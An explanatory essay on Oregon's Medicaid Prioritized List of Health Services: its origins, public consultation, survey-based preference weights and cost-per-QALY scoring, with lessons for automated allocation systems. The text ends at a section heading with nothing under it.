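# Turning public priorities into allocation rules: the Oregon ranked list and its lessons for automated systems

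## What did Oregon set out to do, and why does it matter for automated allocation?

Since 1994, the US state of Oregon has used the Prioritized List of Health Services, which ranks medical treatments from most to least important, to decide what its Medicaid programme pays for. Medicaid is the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes; the states run it and share the cost with the federal government. State officials made the first version of the list between 1989 and 1991, drawing in part on public meetings and a telephone survey. The legislature's budget determines a point on the list called the funding line. Medicaid pays for treatments above the line and usually refuses those below it.

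Oregon is the only state that uses a ranked list to decide what Medicaid covers, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan Benefit Update Project* (2024). Its Medicaid programme now has 1.4 million members, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *State will Increase Payments to Oregon Health Plan Provider Organizations* (2026). The list has 641 lines in 2026, and the legislature funds 470 of them (Wilson, *Notice of Intent*, 2026). Federal permission to refuse care based on its position on the list expires on 1 January 2027.

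In automated allocation, a computer distributes a scarce good by applying a rule, which may be a fixed points formula or a trained model. For the rule to follow the public's values, someone has to convert opinions into numbers, use the numbers to rank priorities, and use the ranking to decide whether each person receives the good. Oregon did all of this publicly more than thirty years ago, and federal auditors reviewed the results. Judging how far Oregon's experience applies to computer systems requires evidence from those systems.

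### Medicaid and the people it left out

In the late 1980s, poor Oregonians generally qualified for Medicaid only if they belonged to a group that federal law recognised, such as families on cash welfare, pregnant women, young children, or people who were elderly, blind or disabled. The fullest account of the period is a May 1992 audit by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the research office of Congress. Terdal (2024) filed the audit and other federal papers from 1992 with the Oregon legislature in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*.

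According to OTA, a family on cash welfare generally needed an income below half the federal poverty level to qualify for Medicaid. *Priority setting in health care*, a later comparison of eight countries, puts the old ceiling at 58 per cent. Under either limit, a family could earn too much for Medicaid and still be unable to afford insurance. The state estimated that 400,000 to 450,000 residents, about 16 per cent, had no health insurance. Roughly two thirds of them had jobs or depended on someone who did, and a third lived below the poverty level.

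Meanwhile, Oregon's own spending on Medicaid rose by almost 19 per cent between 1989 and 1990. States in this position usually tightened eligibility, paid doctors and hospitals less, or dropped a whole type of service, and Oregon did all three. In 1990 its hospitals received only 59 per cent as much for Medicaid patients as for patients on Medicare, the federal programme for the elderly. In 1991 the state stopped paying for adults' dental care.

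In 1987, the Oregon legislature voted to end Medicaid coverage of organ transplants, starting the argument that led to the ranked list. It intended to spend the money on prenatal care for about 1,200 women and basic care for 1,800 children. A seven-year-old boy with leukaemia then died while his family was trying to raise $100,000 for a transplant, although he was not medically eligible for the operation when he died. The legislature's decision may well have been a good one, but it had no stated method behind it. In *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, DiPrete and Coffman likewise explain that the reform began when legislators realised they had no way of allocating money for health care that was both effective and accountable.

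### The bargain of Senate Bill 27

The reform was largely the work of John Kitzhaber, an emergency-room physician and president of the state Senate. The Los Angeles Times' *Oregon Prescribes a Cure for National Health Need* (1989) reported his complaint that American health care "rations people while maintaining an increasingly rich benefit package" for the shrinking number who stay eligible. In other words, states were already rationing care by leaving people out, and nobody had to defend the result.

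Senate Bill 27, which Governor Neil Goldschmidt signed in the summer of 1989, reversed this. Every legal resident with an income below the federal poverty level, then $10,000 a year for a family of three, would get Medicaid. Kitzhaber notes in a later account that this included men and childless couples, whom the old categories had shut out. In exchange, the state would limit which services it paid for. People already on Medicaid therefore stood to lose some treatments so that others could have any coverage. Those existing recipients would also gain some services, including hospice care and, for adults, dental and preventive care.

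The bargain was limited from the start because the bill exempted people who were elderly, disabled, in institutions or in foster care. A 1991 law then scheduled most of them to come under the list in 1993. Oregon would therefore begin with families and children, although much of Medicaid's spending went to other groups. Nationally, people aged 65 and over made up 13 per cent of Medicaid recipients and accounted for 34 per cent of spending, while children made up almost 44 per cent of recipients and accounted for under 13 per cent of spending.

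The state also could not expect to pay for the new members by dropping services. It forecast 96,400 more people on Medicaid by the fifth year if a companion law on employers took effect, and 120,600 if it did not. It estimated the extra cost at about $238 million over five years, $95 million of it Oregon's share, even after savings from the list and from managed care (plans that receive a fixed sum per patient). OTA thought managed care might control costs much more than the list would.

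Two companion laws dealt with uninsured people above the poverty level. Senate Bill 534 set up a subsidised insurance pool for people whom insurers turned away because of existing illness. Senate Bill 935 gave small employers tax credits for insuring their workers. From the mid-1990s, it would also have required them to provide insurance or pay into a state fund, unless 150,000 people had gained coverage by then. The minimum package for workers was to match the Medicaid package, so the list would have defined basic care for much of the working population too. This never happened, and DiPrete and Coffman noted in 2007 that the state had applied the list only to Medicaid and the related insurance programme for children.

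### Who ranks, who prices and who pays

Each line of the list is a condition-treatment pair, such as appendicitis and appendectomy. The same condition can appear more than once with different treatments. On the 1991 list, surgery for chronic inflammation of the middle ear was at line 355 and medical therapy for it was at line 397. Diagnosis has no line because Medicaid pays for diagnostic tests whatever the condition turns out to be.

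The 1991 list used only 709 condition-treatment pairs to cover nearly all of acute and primary medicine. In just over half of them, the treatment was listed only as "medical therapy" or "medical and surgical" treatment. With pairs this broad, some patients who would do very well with a treatment must go without it, while others with a much poorer outlook receive theirs. Pairs narrow enough to prevent that would be too numerous to administer, so the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) regarded the problem as close to insoluble.

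Senate Bill 27 divided the work among three bodies. The Health Services Commission (the Commission) was to rank services by "the comparative benefits of each service to the entire population to be served". It had eleven members, whom the governor appointed and the state Senate confirmed: five physicians, a public health nurse, a social worker and four members representing consumers and purchasers of care. An independent actuary then estimated the cost of funding the list down to various points. Finally, the legislature decided how much money to provide, which set the funding line. In 1991 it chose to fund lines 1 to 587.

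The legislature could not reorder the list or change the actuary's prices. Kitzhaber calls this a firewall between a ranking that would be objective and evidence-based and a budget decision that is political by nature. The Oregon Revised Statutes' *Prioritized list of health services* keeps this separation by barring every state agency except the Health Evidence Review Commission (HERC) from altering the list. HERC, the Commission's successor since 2012, submits a new version every two years and may make only limited changes in between, such as to correct errors or reflect new medical evidence.

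The firewall does restrain legislators, because one who wants a favoured treatment covered must also fund everything ranked above it. The claim that the list is objective is harder to accept. OTA concluded that evidence on outcomes and costs would never be complete enough to rank all of medicine, and that any such list has to rest on value judgments. The law moved those judgments from the legislature to the Commission.

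Senate Bill 27 also set in advance what the state would do if money ran short partway through a budget period. The state had to add funds or stop paying for services, starting from the bottom of the list. It could not remove people from Medicaid or reduce payments for covered services.

### The rule at work

Suppose the list had only five lines. The prices are invented, but the services and their order follow the Commission's 1991 categories.

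| Rank | Condition and treatment | Yearly cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Appendicitis: appendectomy | $8 million | $8 million |
| 2 | Pregnancy: obstetric care | $40 million | $48 million |
| 3 | Asthma: medical therapy | $22 million | $70 million |
| 4 | Damaged hip: hip replacement | $25 million | $95 million |
| 5 | Diaper rash: medical therapy | $5 million | $100 million |

The funding line falls after the last service that can be covered within the budget when costs are added from the top of the list. If cᵢ is the cost of the service at rank i and B is the budget, the line falls after rank k, where k is the largest number for which c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ ≤ B. Medicaid pays only for services ranked 1 through k. With a budget of $95 million, the line falls after hip replacement, and diaper rash goes unfunded.

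If every cost instead turns out 10 per cent higher than forecast, the first four services cost $104.5 million and the first three cost $77 million. Unless the legislature adds money, the state must drop hip replacement, which leaves $18 million unspent. Treating diaper rash would cost only $5.5 million, but the state may not skip hip replacement to fund it. A planner free to pick any affordable combination would fund diaper rash treatment. Oregon gives up that freedom to keep the ranking intact. On a list with hundreds of lines, the leftover sum is much smaller.

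OTA ran the same exercise on the real list. If costs exceeded the forecast by 5 per cent and the state made up the whole difference by cutting services, the funding cutoff would move from line 587 to line 503. The 84 lost lines included hernia repair, treatment of minor burns and medical therapy for muscular dystrophy. They made up about 14 per cent of the funded list but only 5 per cent of its cost, so a small forecasting error could remove many treatments.

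This procedure is an algorithm in the ordinary sense because it is a finite series of steps that takes fixed inputs (a ranking, prices and a budget) and gives the same output whoever carries it out. People wrote the ranking and argued over it, but once the legislature has voted, applying the line requires no further value judgements. Computers came to do much of this work. According to Wilson, the state's claims software organises authorisations, payments and denial notices around the list.

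People still use judgment when they supply the facts for the rule. A doctor chooses the code for a diagnosis, and OTA expected doctors who billed for each service to look for codes above the line. The 1991 list put treatment of terminally ill cancer patients below the line. It defined them as patients with less than a 10 per cent chance of surviving five years, which the doctor had to estimate.

### Federal permission

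Oregon needed federal permission to begin. The federal government pays much of the cost of Medicaid, so a state that wants to depart from the programme's rules must get a waiver under section 1115 of the Social Security Act. Oregon asked for fifteen exemptions, four of which it already had for managed care. The most important for the list was an exemption from the rule on "amount, duration and scope", which generally requires equivalent coverage for recipients whatever their medical condition. Oregon needed this exemption because its list was designed to exclude treatments based on diagnosis.

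The decision lay with the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and its Medicaid agency, known since 2001 as the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), so the federal government also had some control over the funding line. OTA was most disturbed that the plan had no floor, a minimum set of services protected from any shortfall. CMS in effect supplied one in 2012, when it stopped allowing the line to be moved in ways that reduced benefits.

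The dates of approval and launch below come from the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 1989 | Senate Bill 27 becomes law |
| May 1990 | The Commission releases a draft ranking by cost-effectiveness, which it later abandons |
| May 1991 | The Commission issues a list of 709 condition-treatment pairs |
| 3 August 1992 | HHS refuses the waiver, citing the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) |
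| 19 March 1993 | HHS approves a revised plan |
| 1 February 1994 | The list begins to govern coverage |
| January 2008 | Earliest date for lists made by a new ranking method |
| 2012 | CMS bars moves of the funding line that reduce benefits |
| 1 January 2027 | The waiver for the list ends |

### From public values to a single decision

Six steps separate a resident's opinion at a meeting from a patient's refusal letter, and an automated system described as following public values needs some version of most of them.

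- Elicitation is any method of drawing out people's values. Oregon used meetings, hearings and a telephone survey.
- Scoring turns those values, together with medical evidence, into numbers for each treatment.
- Ranking puts the treatments in order.
- Hand adjustment is the moving of items up or down by the commissioners' own judgment, after the ranking method has placed them.
- Application fits the finished rule to one patient, with one diagnosis code.
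- Appeal lets a patient who has met with a refusal contest it.

Public values can drop out at any of these steps. An accurate survey has no effect if the scoring gives it little weight or if commissioners override the scores. A careful ranking doesn't help a patient whose doctor picks the wrong code.

Following the values faithfully would still not settle whether the process was legitimate. Calling a decision-maker legitimate can mean that people accept its right to decide, which a survey can measure, or that it deserves that acceptance, which is a moral claim and needs an argument. DiPrete and Coffman, who worked on the list as officials and so were not neutral observers, are describing acceptance when they write that public support for the process was strong at the outset and never weakened. HHS's objection in 1992 was about whether the process deserved acceptance. It held that the list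 rested in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than other lives, and if that was true, public support did not justify the list.

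## Who was asked what they valued, and what did they say?

Senate Bill 27 required the Commission to hold public hearings and community meetings before it ranked any treatments. The commissioners added a telephone survey on their own initiative. Between September 1989 and early 1990, they collected requests for particular services at the hearings, general principles at the meetings, and numerical ratings over the telephone.

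### The hearings

About 275 people testified at twelve hearings around the state. The law required the Commission to hear from advocates for specific groups, including older people, disabled people, users of mental health services, people on low incomes and providers of care. The Oregon Health Action Campaign, a coalition, helped poorer residents write their testimony and provided transport.

According to the OTA audit in Terdal's filing, about a third of the witnesses were health care providers and administrators, including midwives, chiropractors and massage therapists as well as physicians. Another 125 were consumers, who often spoke for a single service such as organ transplants. About 50 represented interest groups, from renters to migrant workers. Witnesses asked most often for preventive care (especially check-ups for children), mental health care, prenatal care, family planning, dental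 care and addiction treatment. Few named a service they thought deserved low priority.

Testimony of this sort could not produce a ranked list, which needs low priorities as well as high ones. The commissioners concluded from the testimony that their plan should include dental, preventive, mental health and addiction services, but they wrote that it "generally was not useful in measuring treatment effectiveness objectively". In *Combining Deliberation and Fair Representation in Community Health Decisions* (1992), the political scientist Jack Nagel found only two pages on the hearings in the commissioners' long report.

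### The community meetings

The 1989 law called for community meetings to "build a consensus on the values" that would guide spending. The Commission gave the job to Oregon Health Decisions, a non-profit organisation that had drawn about 5,000 people to 300 meetings on health care in 1983 and 1984. Nagel thinks this earlier work did much to shape the law, including its call for community meetings.

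In early 1990, 1,048 people came to 47 meetings, with at least one in every county. Each meeting lasted two hours or more and opened with a half-hour briefing and a slide show on the new laws and the reasons for ranking services.

For the next hour, groups of six to ten people discussed eight invented cases with a trained volunteer. In one case, a patient was getting worse after three heart attacks. A pacemaker would probably help the heart's rhythm but not its general condition, and might make daily life easier. In another, a heavy user of crack cocaine wanted treatment that would take a month in hospital and a year of outpatient care. Participants also sorted nine kinds of care into "essential", "very important" and "important". In the last half hour, the groups reported back to the whole meeting.

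The sorting exercise was the part of the meetings closest to the Commission's own task, because people had to place some kinds of care below others, but nobody tabulated the results. The Commission had originally hoped that people would also fill in a survey at the meetings, but Oregon Health Decisions advised it to keep the time for discussion. The organisers then used the volunteers' reports of the last half hour of each meeting to rank thirteen values by how often people had raised them. The table follows the order in Haas and Hall's *The Oregon Plan* (1992), and the descriptions are condensed from OTA's.

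| Value | What participants meant by it |
|---|---|
| 1. Prevention | Services such as prenatal care and childhood immunisation are essential |
| 2. Quality of life | Care that improves well-being as well as extending life comes before care that only extends it |
| 3. Cost-effectiveness | Good value deserves priority, though some people objected to cost as the main test |
| 4. Ability to function | Independence and daily activities matter |
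| 5. Equity | Everyone should have equal access to adequate care |
| 6. Effectiveness of treatment | Proven treatments come before those less likely to work |
| 7. Benefit to many | Services that help many people come before those that help few |
| 8. Mental health and chemical dependency | Prevention comes before treatment, and some people doubted that society should pay for repeated treatment of addiction |
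| 9. Personal choice | Patients should have more kinds of provider to choose from, or more say in decisions |
| 10. Community compassion | Society owes people relief from pain and suffering, for example in hospices |
| 11. Impact on society | Some treatments, such as those for infectious diseases, also benefit other people |
| 12. Length of life | Longer life matters, but less if its quality suffers |
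| 13. Personal responsibility | People who look after their health come first, and illnesses linked to lifestyle come low |

This table ranks values by how often people talked about them, which is a poor guide to how much they cared. Ability to function came up at about three quarters of the meetings and impact on society at about half, yet six other values rank between them. People may also say little about what they take for granted. Length of life's twelfth place is not good evidence that Oregonians thought saving lives was unimportant.

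The larger difficulty is that the values are so general. For the patient with the failing heart, ability to function favours the pacemaker, since daily life may become easier, but length of life gives it little support if the heart is failing anyway. Cost-effectiveness depends on the price, and personal responsibility might count against a patient who smoked. Someone still has to decide how much of one value is worth giving up for another, because the list of thirteen values doesn't specify this. "Equity" is even more awkward, because many participants raised it as an objection to ranking services for only part of the population.

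### Who came to the meetings

Most of the people at the meetings worked in health care. The best figure for their share is 69.2 per cent, which Nagel takes from the organisers' own report and which counts health care and mental health workers together. OTA gives 69 per cent, Bodenheimer (1997), in *The Oregon Health Plan*, gives two thirds, and Haas and Hall give 56 per cent. Haas and Hall cite no source for their number, but they may have left out the mental health workers, which would explain the gap.

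Nagel takes the rest of the profile from the same report and from the Commission's:

- Two thirds of the participants had a college degree, and another 22 per cent had some college education.
- 34 per cent had incomes of $50,000 or more.
- About 8 per cent lived below the federal poverty level, compared with 11 per cent of Oregonians.
- 9.4 per cent had no health insurance.
- 4.4 per cent were on Medicaid, which is about 46 people in the whole state.

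The list would govern coverage for people below the poverty level, so the participants should be compared with that group rather than with the general population. Fewer than one in ten participants were below the poverty level. Relative to the general population, the shortage of poor people was fairly mild, and the skew by occupation and education was much worse.

The organisers had tried to attract a broader mix of people with flyers in English and Spanish, posters, press releases, and radio and television announcements. Nagel argues that publicity cannot solve the problem, because an evening of discussion takes time and confidence. The people who attend are mostly those who find it easy or have something at stake. Workers in mental health and addiction services came in large numbers, probably, he thinks, because they wanted the plan to cover their services. Their presence may help explain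 why the eighth "value" is a type of service, although witnesses at the hearings had asked for the same thing.

Richard Grant, the president of Oregon Health Decisions, conceded that the small number of people on low incomes was "perhaps our chief concern", but said that meetings with more poor people had shown "no striking differences in values discussed". Nagel points out that Medicaid recipients made up at most 14.3 per cent of attendees in any county. So small a group could easily have disagreed with the others without changing what the meeting discussed, so Grant's comparison is a weak test. Bodenheimer adds that consumer organisations representing Medicaid patients took an active part in the Commission's work. Recipients therefore had advocates, although few recipients were in the discussion groups.

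OTA mostly agreed with Grant. It thought different attendees would probably have expressed the same values, such as high priority for mothers and children and low priority for infertility treatment. This is plausible, but it is a weaker defense of the meetings than it seems, because if almost any group of residents would have produced these thirteen values, the commissioners learned little that they could not have guessed.

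### The telephone survey

A random survey could reach people who would never come to a meeting. Seven of the eleven commissioners were health professionals, and Nagel suspects they also wanted a survey because numbers from the public would spare them from making the value judgments themselves.

The fullest account of the survey is an appendix to the OTA audit, *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992). Interviewers from Oregon State University made about 4,500 calls to random numbers to complete 1,001 interviews. Roughly a quarter of the people who answered refused to take part, and about a fifth broke off. OTA could not tell how they differed from the rest, since most had hung up before giving any details. Haas and Hall also mention separate surveys of disadvantaged groups, but the weights OTA examined came from the telephone interviews.

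An interview took 30 to 40 minutes. The respondent rated 31 descriptions of health from 0, "as bad as death", to 100, good health. The descriptions drew on six limitations, such as needing help to eat, and 23 symptoms, such as stomach aches. Respondents were asked to imagine that each problem was permanent and that they had no others. One described a person who can go anywhere and do anything but has a bad burn over large areas of the body, a combination Nagel found hard to believe. According to the opening script, people's answers would help the Commission "plan future health support programs". The script did not mention that the Commission meant to rank treatments, or that some patients would lose coverage as a result.

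The Commission's analysts converted the ratings into preference weights, which later became part of each treatment's score. For most symptoms, the weight was the average of a figure calculated for each respondent. If someone gave 90 to the best possible state of health and 72 to having trouble talking, for example, that person's figure for trouble talking was −(90 − 72)/100 = −0.18.

Oregon adapted its questions from the Quality of Well-Being scale, which Robert Kaplan and colleagues developed in California. In 1974 and 1975 they interviewed 866 residents of the San Diego area in person. The table shows some of the Oregon weights beside the San Diego weights.

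| Problem, in Oregon's wording | Oregon | California |
|---|---|---|
| In bed, or in a wheelchair that someone else controls | −0.560 | −0.077 |
| Trouble with the use of drugs or alcohol | −0.455 | not asked |
| Walker or wheelchair under your own control | −0.373 | −0.060 |
| Bad burn over large areas of the body | −0.372 | −0.367 |
| Stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea | −0.370 | −0.290 |
| Pain while urinating or having a bowel movement | −0.299 | −0.292 |
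| Trouble talking, such as a lisp or stutter | −0.188 | −0.237 |
| Losses of consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma | −0.114 | −0.407 |
| Glasses or contact lenses | −0.055 | −0.101 |

Some of these results are hard to believe. Oregonians apparently thought an upset stomach was about as bad as extensive burns, and blackouts or coma were less bad than a lisp. The Commission overruled the public on one item, changing respondents' weight for being on prescribed medicine or a prescribed diet from −0.123 to zero. It did not think taking medicine was a serious problem, and it feared counting the same illness twice.

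### How blackouts came to matter less than a lisp

The weight for losing consciousness probably says more about the order of the questions than about anybody's values. Interviewers did not present it on its own, as they did the other symptoms. They began with a very bad state of health and then removed one problem at a time:

1. You have to stay in a hospital or nursing home, are in bed or in a wheelchair that someone else controls, need help to eat or go to the bathroom, and have losses of consciousness.
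2. You have the same problems, but without the losses of consciousness.
3. You are in bed or in the wheelchair and need help, but you can be taken anywhere.
4. You are in bed or in the wheelchair and have no other problem.

The analysts calculated each problem's weight by subtracting one answer from the next. The weight for losing consciousness was the difference between the first two answers, the weight for the hospital stay was the difference between the second and third, and so on. They compared only the last remaining problem, the bed or wheelchair, directly with the best state of health.

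Adding the published weights together recovers the average answers.

| Problems present | Average distance below the best state | Weight of the problem just added |
|---|---|---|
| Bed or wheelchair | 56.0 points | −0.560 |
| + help with eating or the bathroom | 66.6 points | −0.106 |
| + hospital or nursing home | 71.5 points | −0.049 |
| + losses of consciousness | 82.9 points | −0.114 |

Before losing consciousness is counted, 71.5 of the 100 points have already been deducted, which leaves at most 28.5 before the score reaches zero. Respondents' average weight for losing consciousness therefore could not have come near California's −0.407, however much they dreaded it. Being in a bed or wheelchair, by contrast, could be weighted using all 100 points.

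Using a walker or wheelchair under one's own control was also the last problem left in another series of questions, after interviewers had removed being unable to drive and having limited recreation. Its weight of −0.373 is therefore its full distance from the best state, while the two removed problems received −0.046 and −0.062.

OTA offers this only as a possible explanation, and there are others. The Californian category for people who moved their own wheelchairs also included people who limped or had trouble with stairs, which would make it seem milder. That cannot explain the larger gap for people confined to bed, because the Californian wording for that group was also severe.

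Duration might also matter, because Kaplan's respondents in California pictured a problem lasting a single day and Oregon's pictured one lasting a lifetime. A lifetime in bed is plainly worse than a day in bed. But if people had paid attention to duration, most of the other weights should have differed too, and 15 of the 27 that OTA could compare were within 20 per cent of each other in the two surveys. People in Oregon gave a lifetime of pain on urinating almost the same weight as people in California gave a day of it.

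OTA concluded from this agreement between the two surveys that respondents in both states may have ignored the instructions and imagined each problem lasting as long as it usually does. If so, the agreement may not show that the surveys measured something real.

### Contradictory answers

According to the OTA appendix, 381 of the 1,001 respondents, or 38 per cent, gave at least one answer that contradicted another. Early in the interview, people rated a best and a worst state of health. Thirteen per cent later rated some problem above their own best state, and 12 per cent rated one below their worst. Eight people rated the best state lower than the worst. In the series of questions described above, 27 per cent of respondents gave a higher score to a set of problems than to the same set with one problem removed.

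OTA thought people had probably forgotten their earlier scores, since interviewers did not remind them. It also thought the longest questions contained more information than most people can keep in mind at once. Having the questions on paper would have helped with both problems.

Half of the respondents at or below the poverty level contradicted themselves, compared with 37 per cent of those with higher incomes. Medicaid recipients and members of ethnic minorities were also more likely to do so. The survey therefore worked worst for the people the list would affect most. Dropping everyone who contradicted themselves would have left 620 respondents who no longer represented the state. The Commission kept everyone and reported that the contradictions made little difference to the weights.

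OTA corrected the inconsistent answers to see whether they had affected the ranking. If someone had rated a problem above the best state, OTA reset that person's best state to 100. If someone had rated a problem below the worst state, it reset the worst state to 0. It also stretched each person's scores to fill the scale and discarded contradictory answers from the series of questions. Most weights moved further from zero, and the one for using a walker or wheelchair without help went from −0.373 to −0.447. When OTA ranked the treatments again, 49 of the 709 condition-treatment pairs moved by ten or more places, but none crossed the funding cutoff at line 587.

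So the contradictory answers did not cause anyone to lose coverage, but this does not show that the survey was sound. The weights affected the order of treatments only within broad categories, so even a large error was unlikely to move a treatment across the coverage line. The correction also could not fix the questions themselves, and losing consciousness still had a weight of only −0.128 afterward.

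### Whose experience counts

Interviewers also asked people which of the problems they had ever had. For twelve of the 29 problems, OTA found that people who had experienced the problem rated it significantly less bad than people who had not. For example, the 78 people who had used a walker or wheelchair under their own control gave it −0.238, compared with −0.385 from the 922 who had never used one. HHS later cited the survey's bias against people with disabilities when it refused Oregon's plan.

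Interviewers asked whether people had a problem now or had ever had it, so the 78 could include someone who had only used a walker for six weeks after an operation. Experience was associated with milder ratings, but OTA's comparison does not separate people living with a disability from people remembering a short illness.

Using the ratings of people who had experienced a condition would raise some treatments for disabled patients and lower others. A treatment that freed someone from a wheelchair would move down the list, because the improvement is worth 0.385 based on the answers of people who had never used one, but only 0.238 based on the answers of those who had. A treatment that saved the life of someone who would go on using a wheelchair and had no other problem would rise in value from 0.615 to 0.762. When OTA ranked the list with the ratings of experienced people, 45 pairs moved by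 ten lines or more, and six crossed the funding line, three in each direction.

Women also rated two symptoms of painful periods as less severe than men did, and using women's weights would have moved treatment for the condition ten lines down the list. Poverty and Medicaid membership made no significant difference once OTA allowed for other characteristics. This finding supports Grant's claim better than his own comparison of meetings does, although only 90 respondents were poor and many of them had struggled with the questions.

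Within all these groups, people disagreed widely. The average rating for using a walker or wheelchair oneself has a narrow 95 per cent confidence interval, from −0.389 to −0.357, but this accounts only for chance in who answered the telephone survey. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.246, so many were far from the average. OTA gives an extreme example of what an average can hide. If half of a group thinks a condition is as bad as death and the other half thinks it is no worse than perfect health, the group has the same average as one in which everyone rates it halfway between. OTA advised against using the survey's weights to set priorities until researchers had better evidence that such methods work.

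As far as Nagel could tell, nobody had thought to ask the poor whether they wanted the bargain of Senate Bill 27 at all. He proposed paying small groups of Medicaid recipients to meet and discuss it, with separate groups for uninsured people.

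## How was each treatment scored, and why was the first ranking withdrawn?

The telephone survey gave the Commission a preference weight for each symptom and limitation. To score a treatment, the Commission also needed to know how many patients would end up with each problem with treatment and how many without it. It combined the weights with these numbers by adapting the arithmetic of Robert Kaplan's Quality of Well-Being scale, which had also supplied the survey questions.

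### The Quality of Well-Being scale

The scale rates a person's health on a single day from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). It has three levels of mobility, three of physical activity, five of social activity and a list of 21 symptoms, which makes 945 possible combinations. Each of Kaplan's respondents in San Diego rated about 40 combinations from a sample of 343. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate a weight for each level and symptom. A person's score is 1 minus the sum of the weights that apply.

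In an example from OTA's appendix, *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, someone who is wheezing (0.257), spends most of the day in bed (0.077) and can manage self-care but no other main activity (0.061) scores 1 − 0.257 − 0.077 − 0.061 = 0.605. A year in that condition counts as 0.605 of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a measure that weights each year of life by the quality of health in it.

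The same arithmetic works for a whole group. Suppose people live 71.6 years on average, with 4.5 years disabled but out of bed (quality 0.59), 1.9 years confined to bed (quality 0.34), and the rest in full health. Their lives contain 65.2 + 2.7 + 0.6 = 68.5 QALYs, so the loss from ill health is equivalent to losing 3.1 years of healthy life.

Simple addition suits Kaplan's weights better than Oregon's. Oregon let clinicians describe a patient's condition by one symptom and up to three limitations, and its survey gave some limitations very large weights. A patient with bad burns who is in hospital, confined to bed and unable to eat without help scores 1 − 0.372 − 0.049 − 0.560 − 0.106 = −0.087, which is worse than death. No condition fell below zero in Kaplan's results, according to *Cost-Effectiveness Articles* (1999), lecture notes by the health economist Samuel Baker. Oregon's respondents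 had never rated burns together with the other three problems, so the negative score comes from adding the weights, not from anyone's stated opinion.

### Net benefit, worked in full

For each condition-treatment pair, clinicians imagined two groups of patients, one treated and one untreated. They estimated each group's chances, five years later, of being in perfect health, dead, or in one of up to three states of illness in between. If pᵢ is the chance of outcome i with treatment, uᵢ the chance without it, and qᵢ the quality value of that outcome, then

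net benefit = Σ pᵢqᵢ − Σ uᵢqᵢ.

A treatment that changes nothing scores 0, and one that turns certain death into perfect health scores 1.

The OTA audit in Terdal's filing applies this method to surgery for chronic infection of the middle ear. The clinicians used two states of illness. In the worse one, the patient has trouble learning, remembering or thinking clearly (0.367) and is limited in recreation (0.062), which leaves a quality value of 0.571. In the milder one, the patient has ear pain or trouble hearing (0.217), which leaves 0.783.

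| Outcome after five years | Quality value | Chance untreated | Chance × value | Chance treated | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Trouble thinking, limited recreation | 0.571 | 0.25 | 0.1428 | 0.05 | 0.0286 |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 0.10 | 0.0783 | 0.03 | 0.0235 |
| Perfect health | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5000 | 0.91 | 0.9100 |
| Total | | | 0.7211 | | 0.9621 |

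The net benefit is 0.9621 − 0.7211 = 0.2410.

For the ear infection in the first row, the clinicians estimated that 15 per cent of untreated patients would be dead within five years, which is hard to believe. The Commission later classed the condition as non-fatal, although under its own rule a condition was fatal if at least 1 per cent of untreated patients died. If the death rate without treatment were 1 per cent and the other 14 per cent of patients were in perfect health, the untreated total would rise to 0.8611 and the net benefit would fall by more than half, to 0.101.

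The five-year horizon also leaves out temporary relief. A sprained ankle heals within five years with or without treatment, so treating it scores nothing, however much pain it relieves in the meantime. Comfort care for a dying patient also scores nothing, because the patient will be dead by then with or without it. People at the community meetings had said that society owes the dying relief from suffering, but the formula did not count it.

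### Where the probabilities came from

Fifty volunteer groups of practitioners, from heart surgeons to acupuncturists, supplied the estimates. Their panels had 3 to 14 members, and only one panel, usually the most specialised, assessed each pair of condition and treatment. Panels consulted published research for 4 to 5 per cent of their judgments and otherwise relied on training and experience. Coronary artery disease was a rare exception, because one Portland hospital had records of about 20,000 bypass and angioplasty patients.

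DiPrete and Coffman explain that the Commission looked at the published studies and found too little outcome data, so it would have to rely on clinical judgment for most treatments. But general paediatricians and family doctors told the Commission that outcome data for primary care were generally unavailable, and declined to provide estimates for particular treatments.

OTA had its own clinicians check every twentieth pair on the 1991 list, 35 in all. They found the net benefit hard to justify from published information for 22 pairs. They also thought the available symptoms described the illness inadequately for 19 pairs, including stroke and glaucoma. They noticed that a panel had assigned "cough, wheeze, or trouble breathing" to anal fissure.

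Specialists estimated the benefits of their own treatments, and OTA criticised the Commission for doing little to detect exaggeration. Where OTA's reviewers could tell the direction of an error, they found as many underestimates as overestimates, so the estimates look more noisy than self-serving. Patients with the same condition could also differ greatly. The internists gave separate estimates for patients with only that condition, for those with other illnesses as well, and for the average elderly patient, while some other panels gave more general figures. The Commission lost much of this detail when it merged pairs.

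### The formula of May 1990

For the draft ranking, the Commission divided the cost of each treatment by its net benefit multiplied by the number of years the benefit would last:

cost per QALY = C / (NB × D).

Oregon took most costs from Medicaid's payment records, sorted them into 14 ranges and used the midpoint of each range as the cost. Clinicians estimated that a hip replacement lasted about 10 years, while a lifelong benefit was counted from the usual age at diagnosis to age 75. Treatments with the lowest cost per QALY ranked highest.

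This is the standard method. Hadorn, in *Oregon priority setting process*, quotes the health economists Weinstein and Stason's argument that funding services in this order gives the greatest expected health benefit that a fixed budget can buy. But Oregon left out some of the usual refinements. Baker points out that it did not subtract the future medical costs a treatment would save, and did not discount future years, which means counting a benefit for less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, 59 extra years of life are worth only 18.9 years today. Not discounting therefore favoured treatments with very long-lasting benefits, many of them for children.

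Ear surgery cost $1,500 and its benefit lasted 69 years, so OTA's illustration, which uses data from 1991, comes to

1,500 / (0.2410 × 69) = $90.20 per QALY.

An appendectomy costs $122 per QALY, a figure Baker takes from a 1991 article by the physician David Eddy. By these numbers, surgery for chronic ear infections ranks above an operation that saves people from dying of appendicitis. Lowering the clinician's guess at the death rate for untreated ear infections to 1 per cent, as above, would reverse the order without any change in the value placed on life, because ear surgery would then cost $215 per QALY.

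### What people objected to

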